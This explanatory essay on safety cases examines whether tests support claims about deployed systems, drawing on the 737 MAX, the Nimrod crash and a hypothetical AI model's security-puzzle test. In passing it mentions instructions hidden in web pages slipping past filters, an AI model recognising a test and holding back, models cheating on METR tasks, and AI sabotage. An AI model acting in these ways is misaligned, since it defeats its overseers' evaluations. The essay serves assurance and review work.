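Change impact analysis is the work of finding out what a change affects. Tim Kelly and John McDermid applied it to safety cases in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (2001). In their method, the engineer first finds the elements of a GSN diagram that a change challenges, which may be items of evidence, claims or statements of context. The engineer then follows the arrows to every claim that depends on those elements and decides whether the damage to each one is real. The last step is to repair the argument, which may require a new test, a narrower claim or a change to the design.

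Suppose a diagram for the 737 MAX had included the statement "MCAS moves the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees" as context for the claims about false activation. The redesign would have contradicted that statement, and an engineer could have followed the arrows from it to each of those claims. The engineer might still have agreed with Boeing that high speed was the critical condition, but would have had to record that judgement beside the claims, where a reviewer could dispute it.

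The method can find only the connections that somebody has recorded, and the 737 MAX shows how a search can miss the important one. The rules for certifying a new model of an existing aircraft required Boeing to examine each change and the "areas affected by the change". This left out the angle-of-attack sensors, which were the same as on the 737 NG and were not affected by MCAS, even though they affected MCAS, which relied on one of them at a time. JATR recommended that the FAA add "areas affecting a change" to the rule. An engineer following this advice would trace a new function's inputs as well as its effects.

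A developer who adds a web browser to an AI model should ask which claims about the model depend on its having no browser, and what the browser can feed into the model. A filter that checks every instruction a user types may not check instructions hidden in a web page.

People do much of this work by hand. *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (De la Vara, Borg, Wnuk and Moonen, 2016) reports 97 valid responses from practitioners in 28 countries and 16 fields of application, who between them worked with 47 safety standards. The respondents had most often analysed the effects of a change during development, starting from a change to the system's specifications, and without automation. Their most frequent complaint was a lack of adequate tools. The survey is ten years old and depends on who chose to answer, so it is a poor guide to the tools engineers have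 today. But it suggests that, in industries with long experience of safety cases, finding outdated evidence depended on somebody remembering where to look.

In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed automating part of the work, using two ideas from self-driving cars. The first is to write parts of the safety argument in a form that a computer can check for consistency with the current system. The second is to attach a measurable indicator to a claim and set a limit for it, so that somebody has to review the claim when live data crosses the limit. The company with the puzzle test would benefit from a simple check that compares the release number in each test report with the one now in use.

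Live data is less useful for a claim that a rare catastrophe will not happen, because the first clear signal may be the catastrophe. Cârlan and colleagues accept that the original argument still has to be right, particularly where the possible harm is severe. An indicator can also go out of date. If it counts the kinds of attack the old model attempted, it may stay at zero while the new model attempts a different kind.

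Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 lists the claims that must remain true for its conclusions to apply to later models. METR wanted the list to include the claim that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, because weaker safeguards at another developer might give the model more opportunity for sabotage. If another developer started using one at scale, part of Anthropic's argument would become much weaker even though the model hadn't changed.

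### How much does an old record say about a better replacement?

Giving a new system only as much credit as the one it replaces can be too optimistic, even if the new system is certainly better. Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao showed this in 2020 in *On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced by a thought-to-be-better one*. Giving equal credit seems cautious when there is good reason to think the new system is better, for example because its designers fixed known faults and added nothing else.

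Suppose a shutdown system must fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. From the old system's record, engineers are 90% sure that it fails only once in 10,000 demands, but there is a 10% chance that it has a hidden flaw and fails once in 100. They replace it with a system that is certainly at least as reliable, and the new system passes 500 test demands without a failure.

If the engineers reuse the old figures, they will conclude that a flawed system would almost certainly have failed during the test. But the replacement may have reduced a flawed system's failure rate from once in 100 demands to once in 500, which is still twice the rate the requirement allows.

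| | Old system's figures | Replacement with a milder flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of meeting the requirement, before the test | 90% | 90% |
| Failure rate if flawed | 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 |
| Chance that a flawed system passes all 500 demands | 0.7% | 37% |
| Probability of meeting the requirement, after a pass | 99.9% | 96% |

The replacement is at least as good as the old system in every case, but passing the test is weaker evidence that it is acceptable, because a mild flaw is harder to detect than a serious one. Engineers who used the old figures would estimate the chance that it is unacceptable at less than 0.1%, when it could be about 4%. The test is still worth running, since passing it lowers that chance from 10%, but it is a mistake to combine the result with a description of how the old system would have failed.

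Usually nobody is certain that the replacement is better, and that doubt adds to any doubt about the old system. If engineers are 95% sure that the old system meets the requirement and 90% sure that the new one is at least as good, they can justify only 85% confidence that the new one meets the requirement before they test it, because the 5% and the 10% might be separate ways of being wrong.

These results are about systems that become safer as they improve. The company's release 2.1 is presumably better than release 2.0 at most things, including writing code and solving security puzzles. Each of those improvements is a reason to rely less on the old test as evidence that the model cannot break into a network.

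## Why does more testing not reveal the mismatch?

Suppose the company runs its puzzle test on release 2.0 another thousand times. If the average stays at 30%, the company will know release 2.0's score very precisely but will have learned almost nothing about release 2.1. A test records how a system responds to some input. Nobody can tell from those responses whether the claim is about the same system, so somebody has to read the claim and compare it with the system that was tested.

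### A ceiling on confidence

A little probability shows how soon the extra tests stop helping. Write A for "the tested system is safe" and D for "the deployed system is safe". Then

$$P(D) = P(D \mid A)\,P(A) + P(D \mid \text{not } A)\,(1 - P(A))$$

Here P(D | A) is the probability that the deployed system is safe if the tested one is. P(D | not A) is the probability that the deployed system is safe if the tested one isn't, which could happen if somebody fixed a fault before deployment. If the tests bear on D only through A, they change P(A) but not these two probabilities.

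Suppose engineers put P(D | A) at 0.9 and P(D | not A) at 0.3. The formula becomes P(D) = 0.3 + 0.6 × P(A). If successful tests raise P(A) from 0.80 to 0.99, P(D) rises from 0.78 to 0.894. No number of passed tests can raise P(D) above 0.9, the value it would have if the engineers were completely certain about the tested system.

The table assumes that a safe system passes every test and that an unsafe one has an even chance of passing each.

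| Tests passed in a row | Probability that the tested system is safe | Probability that the deployed system is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.992 | 0.895 |
| 10 | 0.9998 | 0.8999 |
| 100 | almost 1 | almost 0.9 |

The first five tests are well worth running because they cut the chance that the deployed system is unsafe from 22% to about 10.5%, but the next 95 together cut it by about another half a percentage point.

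The 0.9 and the 0.3 are guesses, so Graydon and Holloway's complaint about untrustworthy inputs applies to them, but the ceiling doesn't depend on their exact values. As long as A counts in favour of D, passed tests cannot raise P(D) above P(D | A), so no amount of testing will remove engineers' doubts about the link between the two systems.

Some testing does provide evidence about the link. If the company gave the puzzles to several older releases with several sets of tools, and the score barely changed, it would have some reason to expect a similar score from release 2.1. That result would raise P(D | A), while repeating the test a thousand times on one release would not.

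### Several tests, one assumption

Safety cases often cite several tests for one claim, on the reasonable ground that the tests are unlikely to all be misleading. This argument is good only if the tests would mislead for different reasons.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the testers used the wrong release, and that the wrong release passes every test whether or not the deployed release is safe. If they used the right release, it always passes if it is safe and passes each test 10% of the time if it is unsafe. A single pass then has a likelihood ratio of about 5.3 in favour of the deployed release being safe. Treating five passes as independent and multiplying their ratios gives about 4,000, which would raise a probability of 50% to 99.98%. But if all five tests used the same release, their combined ratio is only 10, which raises the probability to 91%. Nearly all the remaining doubt is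 about whether the testers used the right release, and this doubt is common to all five tests.

Engineers know this problem from backup equipment. Ariane 5 carried two guidance units, but the second did not help because it ran the same software as the first.

When several items of evidence for one claim are not independent, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest modelling them with a Bayesian belief net, a diagram that shows which probabilities depend on which. They think trying a range of numbers in it can be very enlightening. In a diagram of the five tests, each test would depend on a single box for the release. If an engineer lowered the figure in that box, the support from all five tests would fall together.

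When an AI developer runs twenty benchmarks through one weak harness, a single missing tool could explain every low score, even though together the scores look like broad evidence that the model lacks some ability.

### Testing the link

The useful test compares the tested system with the deployed one. If that comparison lets engineers raise P(D | A) from 0.9 to 0.98, then with P(A) at 0.99, P(D) rises from 0.894 to about 0.973, well above the old ceiling of 0.9.

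In Assurance 2.0, an author can give the link a claim of its own. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the argument that a test process is sound rests on the claims that the test oracle and procedure are sound and that "the tested software is the actual software". The author also has to show that nothing else could make the process unsound. Another test run would not support the claim about the software. A matching fingerprint would be better evidence, because this number is calculated from a file and almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. For an AI model, the author would also have to compare the instructions, tools and filters, which may not be in the file.

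Fingerprints do not help when the two systems are meant to differ. Holloway and Johnson's *Reducing Our Ignorance* lists conditions that justify very high confidence that a replacement will be at least as safe as the system before it. The replacement must have the same functions, surroundings, components and architecture, and engineers must understand well how the components behave. The old system's test results must also have corresponded well to its performance in operation, and engineers must repeat those tests on the new system. The correspondence between tests and operation is easy to overlook, but unless engineers check it, they cannot tell from a pass whether the tests predict performance in operation.

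Holloway and Johnson also describe a link that fails outside the machine. Anti-lock brakes do everything ordinary brakes do and also stop the wheels from locking. But some people have argued that drivers brake later and harder when they have them, because they feel protected. Tests on a track with a driver who brakes on command would miss this effect, however many times the engineers repeated them.

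Many checks of the link between the evidence and the claim are quick. Checking a fingerprint takes seconds, and somebody who knows the system can often spot a mismatch by reading a page. So the logic explains why further tests don't expose a relevance gap, but it doesn't explain why people keep running tests or signing the documents without checking the link.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a hot pipe in a bay in the lower fuselage. The Defence Secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, to investigate the wider causes, and *The Nimrod Review* (2009) harshly criticised the aircraft's safety case.

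BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the work. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review's figures quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

The project team rated the fire hazard from the hot pipe, listed in the safety case as H73, as "tolerable". The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, wrote its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* partly in response to the review. The manual compares the safety case's statements about this hazard with the facts.

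| What the safety case stated | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the bay | The bay had neither |
| Crews used the hot pipe only when starting the engines | They routinely used it throughout the flight, for air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the surface of the hot pipes cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
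| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours | The fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988, and one a fortnight by 2006 |

The statement about fire suppression was false. The other statements describe an aircraft that was newer, or more gently used, than the one the RAF was flying. Engineers who tested the pipe as the safety case described it would have heated it for an engine start and let it cool. They could have repeated this test hundreds of times without learning how hot the pipe stayed on a long patrol.

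The analysis behind the "tolerable" rating was unfinished. According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". H73 was in both groups. For many of these hazards, the company had given only a vague recommendation that somebody should do further work. The work on H73 had therefore established only that the hazard existed and that nobody had properly assessed it.

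The analysts had also missed the fuel source that the review considered most likely, a valve just in front of the bay. The valve could release fuel during air-to-air refuelling, and the fuel could run back along the outside of the aircraft and seep in through joints. According to the Military Aviation Authority, earlier incidents in service had shown that this could happen.

Either of the other two organisations could have discovered how much was unfinished by reading BAE Systems' reports. The review found that QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. QinetiQ had never clarified its role, and it sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting. The ministry's team put a relatively junior person in charge of the task without enough supervision, did not read the reports carefully, and failed to appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case.

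The Nimrod Review concluded that BAE Systems gave the impression at the 2004 handover meetings that the job was finished, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the customer signed off the supposedly complete safety case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

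Three organisations had therefore approved the safety case, and a later reader might well have counted them as three independent opinions, even though two of them were relying on what the third had told them. This is the same problem as with the five tests and the single release, but with approvals instead of test results.

All three also shared what the review describes as a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This assumption made the safety case seem like a form to fill in. The record was evidence of safety, since an aircraft that often caught fire in this way would not have lasted so long. But it was weaker evidence about the aircraft of 2005, because British Aerospace had fitted the permanent refuelling equipment only in about 1989, the RAF had been using the fleet much more heavily since the late 1990s, and the aircraft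 were old. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) lists this assumption among those that nobody checked.

The review judged that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. But Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* reports BAE Systems' response that the cause "will never finally be determined". Any report of this kind also involves some hindsight, because investigators examine the files of aircraft that crash, and other safety cases may have been just as careless about aircraft that never caught fire. Still, the unread reports and unfinished analyses are documented, and they would have been faults even if XV230 had landed safely.

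### Looking for support

The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" is an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to interpret evidence as supporting it. Critics of safety cases fear this bias most. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made the best-known version of this criticism in 2011, in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) puts confirmation bias first in its list of the problems Leveson sees in safety cases, and the list as a whole resembles Haddon-Cave's.

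Somebody whose job is to argue that a system is safe will naturally collect reasons to think so, and this affects which tests they choose. An author who believes a claim and wants stronger support for it will probably commission another test of the kind the system has already passed. Even if the author is entirely honest, the result will be more evidence about what the earlier tests measured rather than about the claim itself.

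Leveson also criticises the regulators who check safety cases. According to Andrew Rae's summary on a mailing list for safety engineers, they may adopt the mindset of the people who wrote the case, when they should act as adversaries.

Defenders of safety cases acknowledge the risk of confirmation bias. Habli and colleagues consider it a credible criticism that deserves attention, though they reject some other objections as resting on false premises, such as the idea that developers write safety cases only at the end of development. Bloomfield and Rushby call it a natural concern because, "after all, we are engaged in building a case to support the system". They regard competent outside reviewers as a good defence, but note that most are involved late and only occasionally.

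Others doubt that safety cases are any worse than the alternative. Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, it doesn't badly affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the US regulator's behalf. A contributor to a related discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), knew of companies that had presented the same case for the same equipment under both systems, and saw no systematic difference in how assessors approached it. Another message in that discussion accepts that assessors may wrongly approve systems more often where regulators use safety cases, at least in the American oil industry, but objects to blaming this on confirmation bias in the psychologists' sense.

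The Boeing 737 MAX has since weakened Ladkin's argument. Engineers working under the civil system kept their assumption about a four-second response even though a simulator result contradicted it. This partly supports the defenders, because it suggests that people cling to favourable assumptions with or without a safety case. It is also a reason not to rely on the people involved to notice a relevance gap.

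Little hard evidence exists on how large the effect is. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) makes the strongest claim, that researchers have shown it to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Most of the rest is argument from experience. A fair comparison would measure how often each kind of regulation lets an unsafe system through, which is hard because accidents are rare and industries differ so much.

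### Documents written because a rule requires them

Bias arises when authors care about the conclusion, but some authors only need to produce a document. The Ministry of Defence made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. Haddon-Cave found that many of them were compliance exercises, and that secretaries at consulting firms had put a few of these together. The conclusions of these documents tended to be the ones the customer wanted. *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, from the MIT Energy Initiative, calls this a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe.

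An author filling in a safety case's structure needs something to cite under each claim, and a report with roughly the right title is enough. The Military Aviation Authority found that safety cases too often collected evidence without coherently linking it to the claims. It also repeated Tim Kelly's warning about diagrams that state that developers have acceptably dealt with all identified hazards and then simply point to the hazard log. The reader has to open the log to find out whether that is true, and in the Nimrod's case it would have been obvious to anyone who did so that the claim was false.

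Auditors also often fail to ask whether the safety case itself is adequate. Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector who told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that audits tended to "chase paper trails". Auditors mostly checked whether staff were complying with the safety case.

### Who knows about the test, and who writes the claim

To notice a relevance gap, somebody has to know both what the testers did and what the claim says, and organisations often divide that knowledge between two groups. Nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrod at its base, RAF Kinloss, helped write the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed. The only computer that gave full access to it was at a BAE Systems site. Any crew member could have corrected the statement that the hot pipe was in use only during engine start, but none was likely to read it.

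At an AI company, the staff who ran a test may know that a tool crashed halfway through, while the colleague who cites the result a month later has seen only the score.

Haddon-Cave wanted to stop outsourcing safety cases and give operators and maintainers a major part in writing them. This would probably catch more mistakes about how people use the system. But operators and maintainers have relied on the system for years and may be the most convinced that it is safe, so someone independent still needs to read the result, as Haddon-Cave also wanted.

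### Claims that move to fit the results

An author can also close a gap by narrowing the claim to what the test showed, as long as they revise everything that depended on the broader version. The company with the puzzle test could claim only the score it measured, but it would still need a reason to connect that score to break-ins. If the author leaves the higher claims unchanged, the gap moves up the diagram, and a reader who checks the evidence only against the claim directly above it will miss the gap.

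Rewording the claim also makes a good match with the evidence less informative. If the author would have found suitable wording for any result, the match is no reason to believe anything further about the system.

There is little direct evidence of how often authors do this. The nearest is Kelly's description of the "apologetic" safety case, which the Military Aviation Authority repeats. Developers who start the safety case after finishing the design may find a problem when they can no longer afford a redesign. They then build the best argument they can from whatever evidence exists, along the lines of "X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because...". Kelly bases this description on experience and does not count cases.

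### Deadlines and budgets

The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years, but the review found that BAE Systems had rushed its part of the work and cut corners. Meanwhile, the ministry's support organisation was trying to reduce its costs by 20% in five years. Haddon-Cave quotes a former senior RAF officer who said that people once had to be on top of airworthiness, but that by 2004 those who wanted to get ahead had to be on top of their budgets.

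This is one case, and many things went wrong in it besides the pressure of time and money. But there is a general reason to expect deadlines to interfere more with checking whether the evidence supports the claim than with ordinary testing. A developer can test earlier checkpoints, but has to wait for the final version before comparing them with it. The comparison therefore falls in the last few days, when finding an important difference would mean repeating the tests or delaying the release.

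## How do reviewers look for the mismatch?

A reviewer who gets the safety case for release 2.1 a few days before launch cannot examine everything in it, so a procedure helps. Tim Kelly published one in 2007, and SCSC adapted it for the GSN standard. The procedure has four steps, each harder than the last, followed by an audit of the evidence.

1. Work out what the argument is. Find the claims, the evidence and the reasoning that should connect them.
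2. Check the structure. Look for claims with nothing under them, evidence with no clear role, and reasoning that goes in a circle.
3. Check that the author has explained enough. Ask for missing definitions, context and reasons.
4. Criticise the argument. Ask whether the premises, if true, are strong enough for the conclusion.
5. Open the evidence. Confirm that each item exists and supports the claim it is cited for.

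The argument about release 2.1 passes the first two steps in about a minute, since it consists of one claim, one test result and an arrow. It fails the third because nobody has written down why the puzzles are relevant to break-ins, and the author hasn't defined "defended" or "cannot". SCSC sees little point in continuing after a failed step, since an argument may look weak at step 4 only because the author explained it badly at step 3. The reviewer could return the case to the company at this point.

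For step 4, SCSC lists six things to consider, including coverage (whether the evidence addresses the whole claim), dependency (whether separate items share a flaw) and relevance. The company's mistake matches SCSC's example of a subtle relevance problem, in which a claim about a later version of some software rests on tests of an earlier one.

But a reviewer could still miss the mismatch at step 4 if the circle in the diagram says only "Security puzzle test results". The release number is in the test report, which Kelly's order leaves until last. A reviewer looking for relevance gaps should open the report before step 4.

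The early steps take little effort, and software can do some of the structural checks. The later ones need someone who knows the field, particularly to notice what the author has left out. SCSC also suggests that developers review their own cases early, by having staff imagine they are responsible for accepting the system and ask themselves what they would find unconvincing. That may catch a poor choice of test while there is time to run a better one.

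### Comparing the claim with the test report

Kelly's list includes "relevance", but a reviewer needs something more specific to check. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) treats every statement in a case as a claim that an object has a property in an environment. Its example is a case meant to persuade a father that a student called Tim can safely drive the father's son to a football game. If the game is in a different state from the one that issued Tim's licence, the licence is evidence about the right person and skill but the wrong environment.

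For an AI model it is worth dividing these further. The object has a version and a configuration, the property has a threshold, and the environment includes the date as well as the surroundings. The reviewer can then proceed as follows:

1. Set the claim aside and write one sentence, from the test report alone, on what the testers did and found.
2. Put that sentence beside the claim and compare them on all seven points.
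3. For each difference, ask the author for the argument that it does not matter, and for evidence for that argument.
4. Where there is no such argument, narrow the claim.

Reviewers who set the claim aside are less likely to read something into the report that isn't there. Suppose the company ran its puzzle test in March, with one attempt at each question, and will deploy release 2.1 in September.

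| | Claim | Test report | What the company would have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The company's AI model | The company's AI model | Nothing, because these match |
| Version | Release 2.1 | Release 2.0 | The new release is no better at breaking into networks |
| Configuration | With code execution | Without code execution, one attempt per question | Running code and trying again would not help |
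| Surroundings | A defended office network | A list of questions | A real network would be at least as hard for the model as the questions |
| Property | Breaking in without human help | Solving security puzzles | A model that does badly on the puzzles cannot break in |
| Threshold | "Cannot" | 30% solved, with no pass mark set in advance | A score of 30% is low enough to rule out a break-in |
| Date | From September | March | No attack method published since March makes breaking in easier |

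The company could fix the version mismatch by rerunning the puzzles on release 2.1, which might take a day. The threshold is harder to fix, because an intruder needs only one way in and the 30% of puzzles that the model solved might include the skills that matter most. A real office network may also be easier to break into in some respects than puzzles designed to be difficult, because staff choose weak passwords.

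Answering each row separately may not be enough, because differences can combine. Release 2.1 might be no better than release 2.0 until code execution is added, and then much better. The Ariane 5 engineers had tested the guidance unit and simulated the new trajectory, but they had never tested the unit on that trajectory.

If the company has no arguments to offer, this is what its evidence supports:

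> In March, release 2.0, without code execution and with one attempt at each question, solved 30% of the company's security puzzles.

The company could also reasonably make the slightly wider claim that this release, in this configuration, fails most puzzles of this kind, if it can show that its questions are a fair sample. No remaining evidence supports the claim about office networks.

The argument that a difference does not matter can be quite short if someone has tested both conditions. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated that the model had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person 2 hours 42 minutes. Seven of the tasks looked faulty, and without them the estimate was 3 hours 28 minutes. When METR counted attempts in which the model had cheated as successes, the estimate was 3 hours 50 minutes. METR judged that neither change would affect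 its conclusions about risk. It also tested the model in OpenAI's own Codex software. The model seemed to do worse there, though METR could not run exactly the same set of tasks.

Each comparison probably takes an hour or two. A large safety case may cite hundreds of items, so a reviewer has to start with those that support the most important claims. This method cannot reveal a difference that the test report omits, such as the fire-resistant boards in Celotex's wall, or one that none of the seven rows covers.

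Murugesan and colleagues have automated part of this work. To a program for writing assurance cases, they added fields where the author records the object, property and environment of each statement. The program translates these into logical rules, and a solver checks them for inconsistencies. It should be able to flag a claim about release 2.1 that rests on a test of release 2.0, if the author has entered the release numbers. If the author entered "the model" in both places, the entries would match and the solver would miss the problem. Murugesan and colleagues also use language models to help fill in the fields, but describe this support as limited so far.

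### Making the author justify each link

The comparison would be quicker if the company had already written its arguments down, which is the purpose of the confidence argument that Hawkins and colleagues proposed. In GSN, the author puts a small black square on an arrow, with a label pointing to the reasons for trusting that link. Those reasons have to convince a sceptical reader that there are grounds for the link, that the author has identified the remaining gaps in knowledge, and that these gaps are too small to cause concern.

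In SCSC's insulin pump example, the safety case relies on the pump's design document, but patients might have altered their pumps so that the document no longer describes them. The author replies that nobody has reported such tampering, and that the pump's own checks would very probably detect it and raise an alarm. The first reply addresses whether there is any sign of a problem, and the second addresses how much harm a problem would do. The second seems stronger, because a patient who alters a pump may well not report it.

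The company with the puzzle test would have to write that nobody has tested the model with code execution, and then explain why this is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues suggest asking how likely the missing work would be to reveal a problem. In their example, a developer claims that a program will always return a value but has not analysed the code for infinite loops, so the question is how likely that analysis would be to find one. The company would find it hard to argue that testing the model with code execution would be unlikely to reveal a problem.

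This method requires an extra argument for every link, although Hawkins and colleagues expect the main safety argument to become shorter and clearer as a result. Its weakness is that the author writes the extra arguments. An author who has never thought about code execution will not list it as a gap, and one who is convinced that the system is safe will tend to find every gap acceptable.

A reviewer should also read the parts about trustworthiness, because a version mismatch could be listed there or under appropriateness. In the insulin pump example, SCSC puts the risk of using the wrong version of the design document under trustworthiness.

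### Looking for defeaters

Reviewers can also work through a finished case and record every doubt they have about it. These doubts, called defeaters, apply to different parts of the argument.

| Kind | What it attacks | General example | Example for release 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | The case claims that a failure has never happened, but an incident report describes one | In a trial, release 2.1 got into a defended office network |
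| Undercutting | The step from the evidence to the claim | A car is travelling at 80 mph, so the driver is breaking the speed limit, but the road is private | The model could not run code during the test |
| Undermining | The evidence | The device that measured the car's speed was faulty | The marking software rejected correct answers |

A relevance gap is an undercutting defeater in this sense. The car is doing 80 mph, but that does not show that the driver is breaking the law.

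People do not use these words consistently. The rebutting and undercutting examples about the failure and the private road come from SCSC's account of how to review an argument. Its guidance on drawing challenges uses "rebuttal" for a challenge with an argument behind it and "undercutting" for one that cites evidence directly, whichever part of the argument the challenge attacks. SCSC acknowledges the inconsistency and intends to resolve it in the next version. Until then, reviewers should name the claim, arrow or report they doubt rather than rely on the label.

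In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, two reviewers each took one branch of the argument and questioned every element in it. They then criticised each other's work and marked the resulting defeaters on the diagram.

Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to the search for hazards in the system itself, where engineers log each hazard and deal with them one by one. Somebody has to answer each potential defeater by showing that it is not a real problem or by changing the system or the safety case. This can take a lot of work, because a reviewer can in theory always think of another circumstance in which the evidence would be true and the claim false. SCSC advises reviewers to use judgement about which doubts to pursue.

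Version 3 of the GSN standard, published in 2021, added a way to show these doubts in the diagram. The reviewer puts a counterclaim in a rectangle, or a reference to contrary evidence in a circle, and draws a dashed line with an open arrowhead to whatever it challenges. A cross marks anything that the challenge defeats.

For release 2.1, the reviewer would write "The model could not run code during the test" in a rectangle and draw the dashed line from it to the arrow between the puzzle test and the claim about office networks. SCSC warns that it is "all too easy" to challenge evidence that is valid in itself when the fault is in how the author has used it. A cross on the arrow means the company needs a different test or a better reason for linking this one to the claim, whereas a cross on the puzzle test would mean it should run the same test again more carefully.

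The company can then dispute the reviewer's objection, for example by showing that release 2.0 scored 31% when it could run code. If the reviewer accepts this, the cross moves to the objection. The reviewer could still object to the arrow for other reasons, such as the test using the wrong release.

SCSC leaves how far a defeat spreads up the diagram to expert judgement. In one of its examples, a claim loses one of its three supports and remains valid, though weaker. SCSC also lets organisations choose whether an unanswered challenge defeats its target at once or stays open until somebody resolves it. Readers need to know which rule applies, because a missing cross could mean either that nobody objected or that nobody has resolved the objection yet.

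### Starting from the doubts

In eliminative argumentation, the author builds the case itself out of doubts. The author lists the ways in which the claim could be false, then looks for evidence that rules each of them out. For release 2.1, the list might begin like this:

- The model can find and exploit a weak machine when it can run code.
- Release 2.1 has skills that release 2.0 lacked.
- The model can recover from mistakes during a long attack.
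- The model recognised the test and held back.

The puzzle test eliminates none of these doubts. An author who started from this list would probably not have chosen the test, because each doubt points to a different kind of evidence. This gives the approach an advantage over methods that begin with the evidence the company already has.

A count of eliminated doubts, such as three out of four, can misrepresent progress because the one that remains may be the most serious. The count also changes when somebody splits one doubt into five, much as relabelling hazards changed the results in Graydon and Holloway's examples. The method also does not address doubts that nobody has listed.

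A counter-case takes the opposition further. Bloomfield and Rushby define it as an assurance case for the negation of the top claim, though reviewers also build counter-cases against individual steps. A reviewer of release 2.1 could try to argue that the model can break into a defended office network, using these claims:

- It can run the same scanning programs that human intruders use.
- Many office networks contain at least one machine with a publicly known flaw.
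- It can recognise such a flaw in a scanner's output and run a published program that exploits it.

A counter-case can be useful even if it fails. The reviewer may have no evidence for its last claim, but in trying to make the case, the reviewer has identified a test that the company ought to run, in which the model faces a practice network containing one known flaw.

A reviewer can make the same mistakes as an author. If the evidence for the last claim is that a rival's model managed it, the company can fairly ask for the seven-row comparison. If the reviewer can't construct a convincing counter-case, that only mildly supports the original claim, since the reviewer may not have known enough about the system or tried very hard.

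Barrett and colleagues used counter-cases in their review of Google DeepMind's safety case. They brainstormed plausible alternatives, then developed the three most promising into structured arguments in the CAE notation. Before that, each reviewer had read the case alone and noted concerns, so that the group would not settle too early on one view. The team had then checked the scope and logic, built its own model of the system, worked out ways the system could cause severe harm, and weighed the evidence. The two members who weighed it with confirmation theory found that the exercise made them examine the evidence more carefully, but the results were not directly useful.

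A single round of comments took six people about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. They spent part of that time on analysis they would have preferred to receive from Google DeepMind. The reviewers say that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before doing more work. A company about to release a model will not wait three months, so a review this thorough has to start long before the launch or cover only a few important claims.

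### What the reviewer needs to know

Barrett and colleagues could not tell from Google DeepMind's paper whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also the tools, memory and safeguards around it. They inferred that the company's own staff would use the model, but did not know which teams, for what purposes or under what oversight. These gaps leave part of the claim column in the comparison table blank. However well the company has documented its tests, a reviewer can't find a mismatch without a definite claim to compare them with.

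The column for the test report often has blanks too. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on leading AI models, published from 2023 to early 2025, on how fully each described its context, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it. They averaged only 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources, such as whether safeguards were on and how much time they had, and 0.15 for integrity, which covers how the evaluators were chosen and paid.

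Two reporting standards are meant to fill these blanks. In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a checklist for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. Reed and colleagues reproduce its 28 criteria. Staufer and colleagues propose audit cards, which are structured summaries that could accompany any evaluation of an AI system. Each card covers who the evaluators were, how they were selected and paid, what access they had, what they tested and how, and who reviewed the work. It must also give justifications, assumptions and limitations.

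| Point of comparison | What STREAM asks for | What an audit card asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact version tested | What would make the findings obsolete, such as substantial further training |
| Configuration | Which safeguards were active, and how testers elicited the model's abilities | Whether the test covered the model alone or the software around it too, and what access the evaluators had |
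| Property | The danger that the test relates to, with a sample question and answer | Why the measured ability bears on the purpose of the evaluation |
| Threshold | Which results would rule the dangerous ability in or out | How to interpret the scores |
| Date | How long the developer had to interpret the results before deployment | Whether and when the evaluators will repeat the test |

The request for obsolescence criteria is especially helpful for version mismatches. If the puzzle report had stated that its findings would expire when the model gained code execution, anyone citing it for release 2.1 would have seen a warning. STREAM's request for results that would rule out an ability is just as useful for the threshold, because a company then has a harder time deciding after the test that 30% is a low score.

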